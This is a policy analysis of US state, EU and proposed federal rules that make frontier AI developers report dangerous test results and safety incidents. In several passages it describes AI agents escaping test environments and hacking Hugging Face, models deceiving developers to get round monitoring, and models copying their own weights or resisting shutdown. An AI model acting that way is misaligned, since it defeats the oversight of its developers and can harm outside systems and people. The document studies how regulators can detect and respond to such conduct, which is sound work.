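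Chip monitoring would miss a lot of research. Scher cites work showing that researchers developed about half of the technical advances behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100s, a common AI chip, can provide. He knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small. Tests of existing models can also be cheap. Anthropic's HAWK attack cost roughly $100,000, too little for an inspector to notice when comparing a frontier developer's total chip use with its declared projects.

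Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, especially once AI systems can do most research without human experts. Such sites would severely weaken a worldwide ban, but they matter less for a disclosure law because a frontier developer is a known company with offices, employees and a model that outsiders cannot easily obtain. Inspectors would mainly need to check whether the company had declared all its work on that model. They would still miss a secret laboratory or a thief with a stolen copy, so the law could not assure the public that nobody was doing dangerous research.

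The screening model in Scher's proposal would also be a form of managed access. It could search a developer's code and logs, and inspectors would learn only that a project appeared to fall under the law, without seeing the code. Developers already use similar software to find bugs and to detect customers who misuse their models. It would be harder to convince an outsider that the screening covered every relevant machine. The regulator could reduce this problem by requiring logs that staff cannot edit and choosing for itself which logs to examine.

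Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to work best against hidden projects. He suggests copying the Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A disclosure law could offer such rewards without giving inspectors access to every computer. Employees would also need a protected way to report classified or hazardous findings to the regulator, so that they would not have to choose between staying silent and telling a journalist.

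## California, New York and Illinois: the first state laws on frontier AI disclosure

California was the first US state to make frontier developers disclose how they handle catastrophic risks. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York and Illinois have since passed laws that copy most of its wording. None of the three states sends inspectors into companies, as nuclear regulators do, or requires developers to get approval before releasing a model.

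### What SB 53 requires

California's *SB 53*, available in full on GovBuddy, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the law's duties apply only to large frontier developers.

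The Act is about catastrophic risk, which it defines narrowly. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of these things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
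- evade the control of its developer or user.

A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework. In it, the company explains how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased models from theft and manages the risks of using its own models internally. The company must publish and justify any material change within 30 days. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the bill prescribes no particular standards for these disclosures. A company with a vague framework therefore has less to comply with than one with a strict framework.

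Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new model, giving basic facts such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They can redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing what the redaction protects, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The Act does not expressly let the state demand that version, though the attorney general could presumably seek it in an investigation.

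Developers send two kinds of report to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers send summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Both kinds of report are exempt from public-records requests.

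The Act also protects whistleblowers, but only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can tell the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the Act. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. Other employees keep their general right to report violations of the law, but an alarming test result is not in itself a violation, so an engineer on another team who reported one would be taking a bigger risk than a covered employee would.

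Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. That is less than 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company the Act defines as large. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that hid an incident would face no fine under the Act.

### Whether a developer must report a dangerous test result

Suppose a large developer discovers before release, without anyone coming to harm, that its model could help someone make a biological weapon. The 15-day duty would almost certainly not apply. Section 22757.11(d) lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and the first three require harm:

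- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The fourth doesn't require harm, but it covers a model's conduct, whereas the result in this example is about an ability. It also excludes deception during tests designed to provoke it.

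Two other clauses could bring the finding out, usually later and in less detail:

| Clause of SB 53 | What starts the duty | Who learns, and when | Does it cover the finding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22757.13(c): incident report | One of the four listed incidents | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days | Almost certainly not |
| 22757.12(d): internal-use summary | The developer assesses catastrophic risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on the developer's schedule | Only if it bears on internal use |
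| 22757.12(c): transparency report | The developer releases a new or substantially modified model | The public, by the release date | Yes, in summary, unless the developer redacts it |

The internal-use clause matters most for a model that stays inside the company, because such a model never needs a transparency report. A test result showing that agents could escape their isolated environment would clearly bear on internal use. But a trial showing that the model helps novices grow a virus is mostly about what customers might do with it, so a developer could reasonably wait until release to report that result.

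A developer can also create a stricter duty for itself, though few companies have much reason to. If it promises in its framework to tell the government when a model crosses a threshold, breaking that promise violates the Act.

In August 2026, OpenAI said that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold at which it might carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, and that the company had paused some internal work on it, according to Fortune. Under SB 53, OpenAI would have sent the state an assessment of what this meant for internal use in a confidential summary, perhaps months later. The public would have had to wait until the model's release to learn of the finding, but OpenAI chose to announce it earlier.

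The encryption weaknesses that developers reported to the federal government in 2026 may fall outside the Act. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers a model that helps people make certain weapons, but covers cyberattacks only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. A mathematical method that a model discovers and people then use to break encryption fits neither description well. Anthropic and OpenAI would probably not have broken California law by keeping the weaknesses secret.

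### How New York and Illinois differ

Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the final version of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Illinois followed on 6 July with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Illinois act was the first state law to require outside audits of AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

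Both laws use California's definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident. A dangerous test result would therefore not start their incident deadlines either. They differ from SB 53 in these respects:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has facts to support a reasonable belief, that one has occurred | 72 hours after the developer has facts to support such a belief |
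| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Other schedules for internal-use summaries | The developer chooses | The office must agree | The agency must agree |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |

The reasonable-belief standard should stop a developer from delaying a report until it has finished investigating. New York's office can also add reporting requirements by regulation if it decides they would improve safety and transparency. It could try to use this power to require prompt notice of dangerous test results.

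New York also lets its office share internal-use summaries with other government bodies. SB 53 expressly allows California officials to share incident reports and whistleblower reports with the federal government, but it has no such provision for these summaries. This gap is unfortunate because the summaries are the most likely place for an unreleased model's abilities to appear. An emergency office that received a worrying summary might well want CAISI, the federal testing body, to read it.

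Of the three states, Illinois requires developers to give outsiders the most access. A large developer must hire an auditor who has no financial interest in the company, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, though the developer can insist that the auditor read them on site and take no notes. The developer must publish the auditor's report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

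The auditor checks whether the company complied with the Act's framework and transparency rules, so a company could pass the audit even if its model is dangerous. An auditor who compared the internal test results with the transparency report might notice that an alarming result was missing. But the state might not find out, because the Act guarantees officials only a redacted copy of the audit report.

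The other two states considered audits and dropped them. An early version of California's SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, according to another State Assembly analysis. New York's legislature passed an audit requirement, but it was dropped during months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry, according to *Show Your Work* (2026) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights.

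### The first year in California

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and the state's response is the clearest public evidence of how California interprets SB 53. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said at a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts, which did not trigger the law either.

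Snow's reading is open to dispute. The Institute for Law & AI thinks it is far from clear that the three state laws would have required a report. Nobody was hurt, and the known damage was far below $1 billion. But SB 53 counts "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" as an incident and doesn't specify whether the harm itself must be catastrophic. It is also debatable whether the clause on deception applies, since the agents got around OpenAI's controls but a court might not call that deceiving OpenAI. The exception for tests might not have helped the company, because OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, not their willingness to deceive it.

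Whichever reading is right, the officials responsible for the law did not think it required OpenAI to report the year's best-known loss of control over AI agents. The legislature had written that timely reports would let the government respond when dangerous capabilities emerge, but its definition of a reportable incident mostly covers events that have already hurt people.

Outsiders cannot yet tell how many other incidents developers have reported. California's Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymised summary each year starting in January 2027, and the state's attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. New York's first summary is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. Because there are so few frontier developers, officials may have to leave out a lot to keep the companies anonymous.

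State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Newsom should have signed his stronger 2024 bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). SB 1047 would have required safety testing and yearly outside audits, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). OpenAI once opposed SB 53 but now wants California to toughen it.

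The state began to respond in September 2026, when Newsom signed two laws about auditors. One lets the state approve organisations that check AI models for safety risks, and the other creates a compulsory register of AI auditors from 2029. Moses notes that neither requires a developer to have an audit. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), issued the same month, went further. Moses writes that it asked agencies for recommendations on compulsory outside checks, auditors who work inside companies, and wider incident reporting. On 18 November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the next steps towards mandatory standards.

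On 7 December, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1. The bill would require developers to assess severe threats before using a model internally and before releasing it, and the state would assign evaluators to large developers, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). If AB 1 passes and Congress does not override it, it would fill the biggest gaps in SB 53.

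### Trust but verify

Critics of SB 53 object that California has no systematic way to check whether developers comply. Companies write the summaries the state receives, and the Act doesn't provide for inspections, audits or government tests. Moses complains that companies' own risk reports consistently underestimate threats and leave out important information. The attorney general can punish a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk, but only if someone discovers that it is misleading. DuPont kept its 1981 results on PFOA from the EPA for 20 years under a law with much larger potential penalties than SB 53's.

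The main reply is that the law is meant to generate evidence first. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report with Scott Singer as lead writer, warns that policymakers may entrench rules that don't work if they regulate AI too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices, and relies on government to verify their claims. Legislators can then write better rules. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise calls compulsory transparency the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

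This is a good argument for starting with disclosure, but it doesn't justify SB 53's high threshold for reporting incidents. A law meant to produce evidence should require reports well before a catastrophe, since near misses are often informative. The EPA has a right to hear about a study in which only rats fell ill, but California's officials had no such right to hear about the Hugging Face incident.

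SB 53 also does much more to establish trust than to provide verification. The Carnegie report accepts part of this criticism. It recommends that California strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and ensure that government receives enough information about serious incidents. It also lists basic questions the state still has to settle, including which companies the rules should cover and how detailed their frameworks should be.

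### Whether the state can use what it receives

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues at Stanford argue in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024) that disclosure rules in general can fail for technical or institutional reasons. Nobody may be able to reliably produce the information a regulator needs, or the agency may lack the staff and skill to use it.

The technical problem is serious for dangerous capabilities, as the very different results of the 2026 biology trials suggest. A developer could send California an honest summary saying that it cannot rule out a danger, and the state still would not know whether the danger is real. Stricter reporting rules would not fix this, but access to the underlying tests might let a specialist form a view.

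Money would make the institutional problem easier to solve. New York and Illinois will charge large developers for the cost of running their schemes, but California's SB 53 does not. California's Office of Emergency Services mostly prepares for disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, though one of the Carnegie report's writers now works there. Without enough specialists, the office could build up a backlog like the EPA's. It will receive far fewer reports than the EPA, but warnings about AI models go out of date much faster.

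SB 53 also requires little detail about incidents. Its incident form has to cover only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the company was using the model internally. An official could not tell from this whether other developers' models are likely to have the same problem. SB 53 lets a developer amend its report but doesn't require it to answer follow-up questions. Under the RAISE Act, New York's office can write rules that require developers to provide further information after an incident.

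## The European Union's AI Act: reports to a regulator and powers to examine models

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) goes further than the American state laws. It requires developers of the most powerful models to give detailed evidence about the risks to the European Commission, the EU's executive, which acts through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to demand documents, examine models itself and impose large fines. The Act applies to companies worldwide that supply models to the EU market. However, most of its duties depend on a model reaching that market, and much dangerous-capability research concerns models that have not reached it and may never.

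### Duties on developers of the most powerful models

The strictest rules cover general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives examples such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold.

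A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the computing threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers plan their computing in advance, so the Commission may hear of a powerful model before its training ends. But the notice is about computing power and need not mention any dangerous capability.

Article 55 then imposes four duties. The developer must test the model, including by adversarial testing, and must assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, release or use. It must report serious incidents "without undue delay", and it must protect the model from theft and attack.

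The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to a death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a violation of laws that protect fundamental rights. An alarming test result is none of these, so the duty to report serious incidents does not cover it, and neither do the American state laws.

### The Code of Practice and who signed it

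The Act leaves the details to a voluntary code. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns the four duties into specific commitments. The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

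Meta has the same duties under the Act as developers that signed the Code. A developer that doesn't sign must show the Commission that it meets those duties in another adequate way. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that signing brings a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. But a developer that hasn't signed isn't committed to the Code's exact deadlines, so the Commission would have to argue in each case about what "without undue delay" means.

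### What signatories must report

A signatory must give the AI Office a model report by the time it places a model on the market. If the Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days later, provided the company sends a shorter version at once. The report must include:

- what the model can do, and how the company has used it and expects to use it, including to develop other models;
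- why the company considers the risks acceptable, and what would make that judgement wrong;
- the results of its tests, with at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test;
- any available reports by outside evaluators, or an explanation of why there were none.

The random samples are especially useful because they let officials see more than a developer's summary. Outside readers of Anthropic's published assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 had to trust the judgement of human red-teamers. A few transcripts might reveal that a test was too easy or a grader too generous, though they would not settle whether the red-teamers' judgement was right.

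The company must update the report if it has reason to believe that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. For its most capable models, it must generally do so at least every six months. The AI Office gets the report unredacted, except where a national security law that applies to the company requires redactions, and the public gets at most a summary.

For serious incidents, the Code adds cybersecurity breaches to the Act's list and sets deadlines that start when the company learns of its model's involvement:

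| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, such as a cyberattack or a model copying its own weights to an outside computer | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a violation of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

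The company must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The reports must cover the chain of events, the model's role and the root cause. California's short form requires far less.

If Australia had had a similar five-day rule, OpenAI's report on the Medicare breach would have been due within five days of its security team having a record of the breach, more than three weeks before the company emailed the government.

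### Outside evaluators under the Code

Signatories must test a model for systemic risks before release and have qualified independent evaluators test it too. A company can skip the independent testing if the model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be acceptable. It can also skip it if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable. Companies could use this second exception as an excuse to avoid independent testing, though they have to explain their use of it in the model report.

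An evaluator must have expertise in the risk and adequate information security, and must commit to protecting the company's secrets. The company must give the evaluator enough access, information and time. For most risks the Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days, and where appropriate it expects access to a version of the model with its safeguards removed. The company may not store or analyse the evaluator's test runs without permission, because it could use them to learn the questions and train the model to pass.

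After release, signatories must also give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the model, again including the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code's legal protection applies at this later stage. Signatories promise not to retaliate, by legal or technical means, against evaluators for testing the model or publishing what they find. Evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger public safety or use their findings as threats. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which can delay publication by at most 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for instance because publishing would materially increase the risk.

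This is a safe harbour, a promise that good-faith research will not lead to a lawsuit or the loss of an account, but it is rather weak. The company makes the promise to the Commission, and an evaluator probably could not enforce it in court. The company also selects the evaluators, using criteria it must publish, whereas public authorities approve the researchers under the EU's Digital Services Act.

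### What the Commission can demand

The Commission can require developers to provide documents and information, and if these are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its Scientific Panel of independent experts. If it finds a problem, it can order the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

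Under the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, the Commission issues a decision specifying the access it wants for an evaluation and the deadline. It can ask for the model's weights, its source code, the computers that run it, and the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state during a test. It can have all the access the company's own employees have, and possibly more. It can also require the company to switch off logs that would trace what the examiners did, which protects the tests in the same way as the Code's rule on evaluators' data.

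The Commission can appoint independent experts to do this work. When judging their independence, it must consider shared ownership, staff or funding, and any contract with a developer in at least the previous 12 months. This is sensible, but it may count against some of the most experienced evaluators, whose main clients are developers. A developer can object to an expert, but the Commission decides.

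Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with sales of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million, whereas California's maximum is $1 million per violation. A company can be fined even if its model is safe. Refusing a request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation can each lead to a fine, according to Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, quoted in The Next Web. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, and for a continuing offence that period starts only when the offence ends. A company that hid a result for decades, as DuPont did, could therefore not rely on the period expiring while it kept the result hidden.

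These powers let the Commission require much of what it previously had to persuade developers to provide. The EU asked for access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June 2026. The Commission's capacity is now a bigger constraint. Of the AI Office's 140 staff, 40 work on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. That team is large compared with California's but small for checking every frontier developer in depth.

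### How the Commission protects secrets

Officials and appointed experts must keep trade secrets and other sensitive information confidential, and the Commission must check an expert's information security before appointing them. In formal proceedings, the Commission can require a company to justify, document by document, why material is confidential and to supply a version that others can read. If the company doesn't, the Commission may treat the material as non-confidential. It can also publish confidential information if there is an overriding public interest, after giving the company at least a week to object.

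A company facing a fine has the right to see the evidence, some of which may come from competitors. The Commission can limit access to the unredacted file to named lawyers, economists and technical experts from outside the company, and can require them to read it on the Commission's premises. These rules come mainly from competition law and protect commercial secrets well. A working recipe for a pathogen would need stricter handling than a price list, but the regulation requires little beyond appropriate security. The Commission would be wise to examine such results at the developer's offices rather than collect them in Brussels.

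### Whether the Act covers unreleased models

The Act does not apply to "research, testing or development activity" before a model reaches the market or a system goes into use. Its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reads these exclusions literally and says the Act regulates only models on the EU market. On this narrow reading, a developer could test a dangerous model for years, or use it daily inside the company, without having to report it to the Commission.

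*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out the broader reading, which separates testing a model from using it. The Act defines placing a model on the market as first supplying it for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity", even free of charge. A company that gives a model to its own staff for their daily work arguably does this, and the Commission's guidelines list use in internal processes as an example of placing a model on the market. Pistillo is more persuaded by Recital 97, an explanatory passage in the Act that treats a model as being on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into use. Developers usually have to do this before a model can write code or run experiments for them.

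The same recital also supports the narrow reading, because it exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A model that helps build the company's next product may well be essential, but a developer would dispute that. The Act also exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research. The broad reading also needs some link to the EU, such as European staff who use the model or its output. Pistillo concludes that the Act could cover internal use but probably does not cover testing before any such use.

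The broader reading fits the law's purpose better. Article 55 refers to risks from a model's development, and the Code commits signatories to assessing risks throughout a model's life and continuing development only if those risks are acceptable. But these duties may apply only to models that eventually reach the market. If the legislators had meant to cover models that never reach it, they could have said so plainly, as California did.

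### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' break-ins before its powers began. OpenAI had notified the EU under the Act about the Hugging Face hack, according to a report linked in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. California officials had said that their state's law did not require a report. OpenAI's notice doesn't prove that EU law required one, since the company may have notified the EU as a precaution.

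The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers on 24 August, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk. It also opened a channel for whistleblowers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Employees can use it to report a dangerous finding even if their company has no duty to do so.

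OpenAI and Anthropic had also voluntarily handed over documents about the break-ins. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the Office judged these documents insufficient and sent requests. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) says the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

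On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. The Commission would say only that it was assessing the companies' replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the theory behind the plan, which is that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research even if the Act exempts research. Some lawyers doubt this because both companies were testing models when the break-ins happened.

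OpenAI has a fairly strong defence for the model mainly involved in the Hugging Face attack, because it never meant to release that model. The defence is weaker for any other model in the test that was already on the EU market, because OpenAI's duty to manage that model's risks had already begun. Whether a model was already on the EU market also matters for Anthropic's models.

The Commission might also argue that the exemption stopped applying when the agents left the test environment, since it does not cover "testing in real world conditions". That argument looks difficult because the Act uses the phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, and nobody planned these attacks.

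The Commission can use its investigative powers before opening a formal case, so it may learn a lot without settling the legal question. A company that thought a request went beyond what the Act allows could refuse it and challenge any fine in the EU's courts. Neither company seems to have done so.

### Whether a developer must report a dangerous finding

Suppose tests show that an unreleased model can help a novice make a virus. Under the Code, the duty to report this would depend on what the developer does with the model:

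| Situation | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| The company is only testing the model | No report | Probably no report |
| Staff use the model in their ordinary work, but the company does not release it | No report | A model report, due when that use begins |
| The company releases the model in the EU | A model report, due by release | The same, unless internal use already required one |
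| The finding shows that a model already on the market is more dangerous than the company thought | An updated report on the released model | The same |

The last row might matter more often than it seems, because a new way researchers find to get dangerous help from an unreleased model may also work on the version customers already use.

Neither reading requires a company to tell the Commission promptly about a finding made during testing. The EU could amend the Act to require companies to report an alarming result in a listed test within a set time, whatever they plan to do with the model. This would bring the Act closer to section 8(e) of the US chemicals law, which also covers chemicals still in development.

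For the same reason, the Act would probably not have covered the encryption weaknesses of 2026, which Anthropic and OpenAI found while testing unreleased models. Even a later model report might leave them out. If the NSA made its draft rules on cryptography research binding, American law could require the companies to redact the findings, and the Code would allow the redactions.

Even where a duty applies, the Commission depends heavily on what developers tell it. In an open letter to EU leaders in November, which Uuk summarises, signatories including the AI researcher Stuart Russell complained that the most demanding obligations rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. The Commission already has most of the legal powers to do this, at least for models on the market, but it has had them only since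 August and has yet to announce a compulsory evaluation.

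## Proposals in the US Congress: from incident reports to assigned evaluators

The US federal government briefly required AI developers to report their test results. President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government collect information from industries important to national defence. The order covered companies developing, or planning to develop, a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if the model was trained mainly on biological sequences. Companies had to tell the Commerce Department about their training runs, their protections against model theft, and their models' performance in adversarial tests.

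This duty covered findings as well as incidents, and it applied before release. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly but never finalized it. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

Members of Congress have since proposed several laws that would be harder to undo. None has passed, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any still pending when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

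### The AI Incident Reporting Act

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), H.R. 9477, in the House of Representatives in June, and it went to committee. Despite its name, the bill covers findings too. It gives the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to set thresholds and designate the models and developers that could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. A designated developer would then have seven days to report once it knew, or reasonably believed, that one of these things had happened:

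- a model tried to evade human oversight, deceive evaluators, resist shutdown or gain access it was not supposed to have;
- someone stole a model's weights or made a credible attempt to, or the model tried to copy them out itself;
- a model showed capabilities that could materially help with cyberattacks on important software or infrastructure;
- a model showed capabilities that could materially help people to obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons;
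- a model showed, without prompting, that it could greatly speed up or automate AI research, and the developer believed this could seriously affect security or safety;
- one of these dangers nearly caused serious harm, and only luck prevented it.

The Secretary could add to the list. The first item exempts behaviour that appears only in a test designed to provoke it, if the model is not yet in ordinary use and would not behave similarly in ordinary use. That exemption probably would not have covered the warning signs at OpenAI in May 2026, when agents reached the internet without permission. If OpenAI's models had been designated, the company would have had to report in early June, about a month before the agents broke into Hugging Face. However, the bill does not specify whose knowledge counts as the company's, and OpenAI could have argued about that.

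Moran's bill would also have covered the encryption weaknesses of 2026 fairly well. Its cyberattack clause mentions the discovery of vulnerabilities in "widely used digital infrastructure". The developers would have reported to the Commerce Department, which could have shared the reports with the NSA. Each report would have had to include the date or approximate period of discovery, which Anthropic and OpenAI have kept from the public.

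The bill's requirements are less clear when a developer cannot rule out a capability, as Anthropic could not when it released Claude Opus 4. Being unable to rule something out is different from reasonably believing it. But the bill's test is only whether a capability "could" materially help someone build a weapon, so a cautious lawyer would probably advise the company to report.

### What the government could do with the reports

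If a report described an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm, the Secretary would have 48 hours to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs. The Secretary would also have 30 days to tell them about any supplemental report. Read literally, the bill does not require the Secretary to tell them about a less urgent initial report, an omission that looks like a drafting mistake.

The bill exempts the reports from federal and state disclosure laws, so the public would not see them. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the company that submitted it, and no government could use the information to regulate that company or take enforcement action against it. The bill makes exceptions for preventing a risk to security or safety and for enforcing the reporting duty. People harmed by a model could still sue if they got their evidence elsewhere.

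These limits should make companies more candid, but they could also make the reports less useful. The EPA uses reports of chemical risks to help decide which tests to require. If the Commerce Department ordered a developer to fix a weak safeguard, it could argue that the order prevents a risk, and the developer could reply that the order is regulation. The bill does not say how to distinguish the two.

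Enforcement looks stronger. The department could inspect records, demand documents and compel testimony to check compliance. Unlike the EPA with DuPont, it would not have to wait for a lawsuit to expose a hidden result. Fines could reach $2 million for each day of a continuing violation. But the bill gives researchers outside government no access.

The bill's main weakness is that it leaves so much undefined. It does not say how much help is "material", or what scale or sophistication would pose a "serious" risk. The department would have to write rules that clearly describe what developers must report, and the bill's duties would not begin until the department had designated some models. Designation is also circular, because the Secretary is supposed to designate models partly by their dangerous capabilities, which the government may not know about until a developer reports them. The Secretary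 could avoid this by designating whole classes of models, defined, for example, by the computing power used to train them.

Writing such rules can take years. In March 2022 Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyberattacks within 72 hours, once the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had written detailed rules. The agency proposed its rule in 2024 but missed the October 2025 deadline for the final version, so the duty had still not taken effect three and a half years after the law passed. Moran's bill allows 180 days to write rules on a subject where experts agree less. Congress could reduce the delay by putting a short list of reportable results in the statute and letting the department add to it later.

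### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in the House on 23 July, two days after OpenAI publicly acknowledged that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. LegiScan's bill tracker, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), lists four more sponsors from both parties and shows the bill pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

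The July text sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier also has the duties of the tiers below it:

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development, both over 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire a yearly compliance auditor; register; report on internal use |
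| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development, both over 36 months | Have a licensed outside organisation assess its safety continuously |

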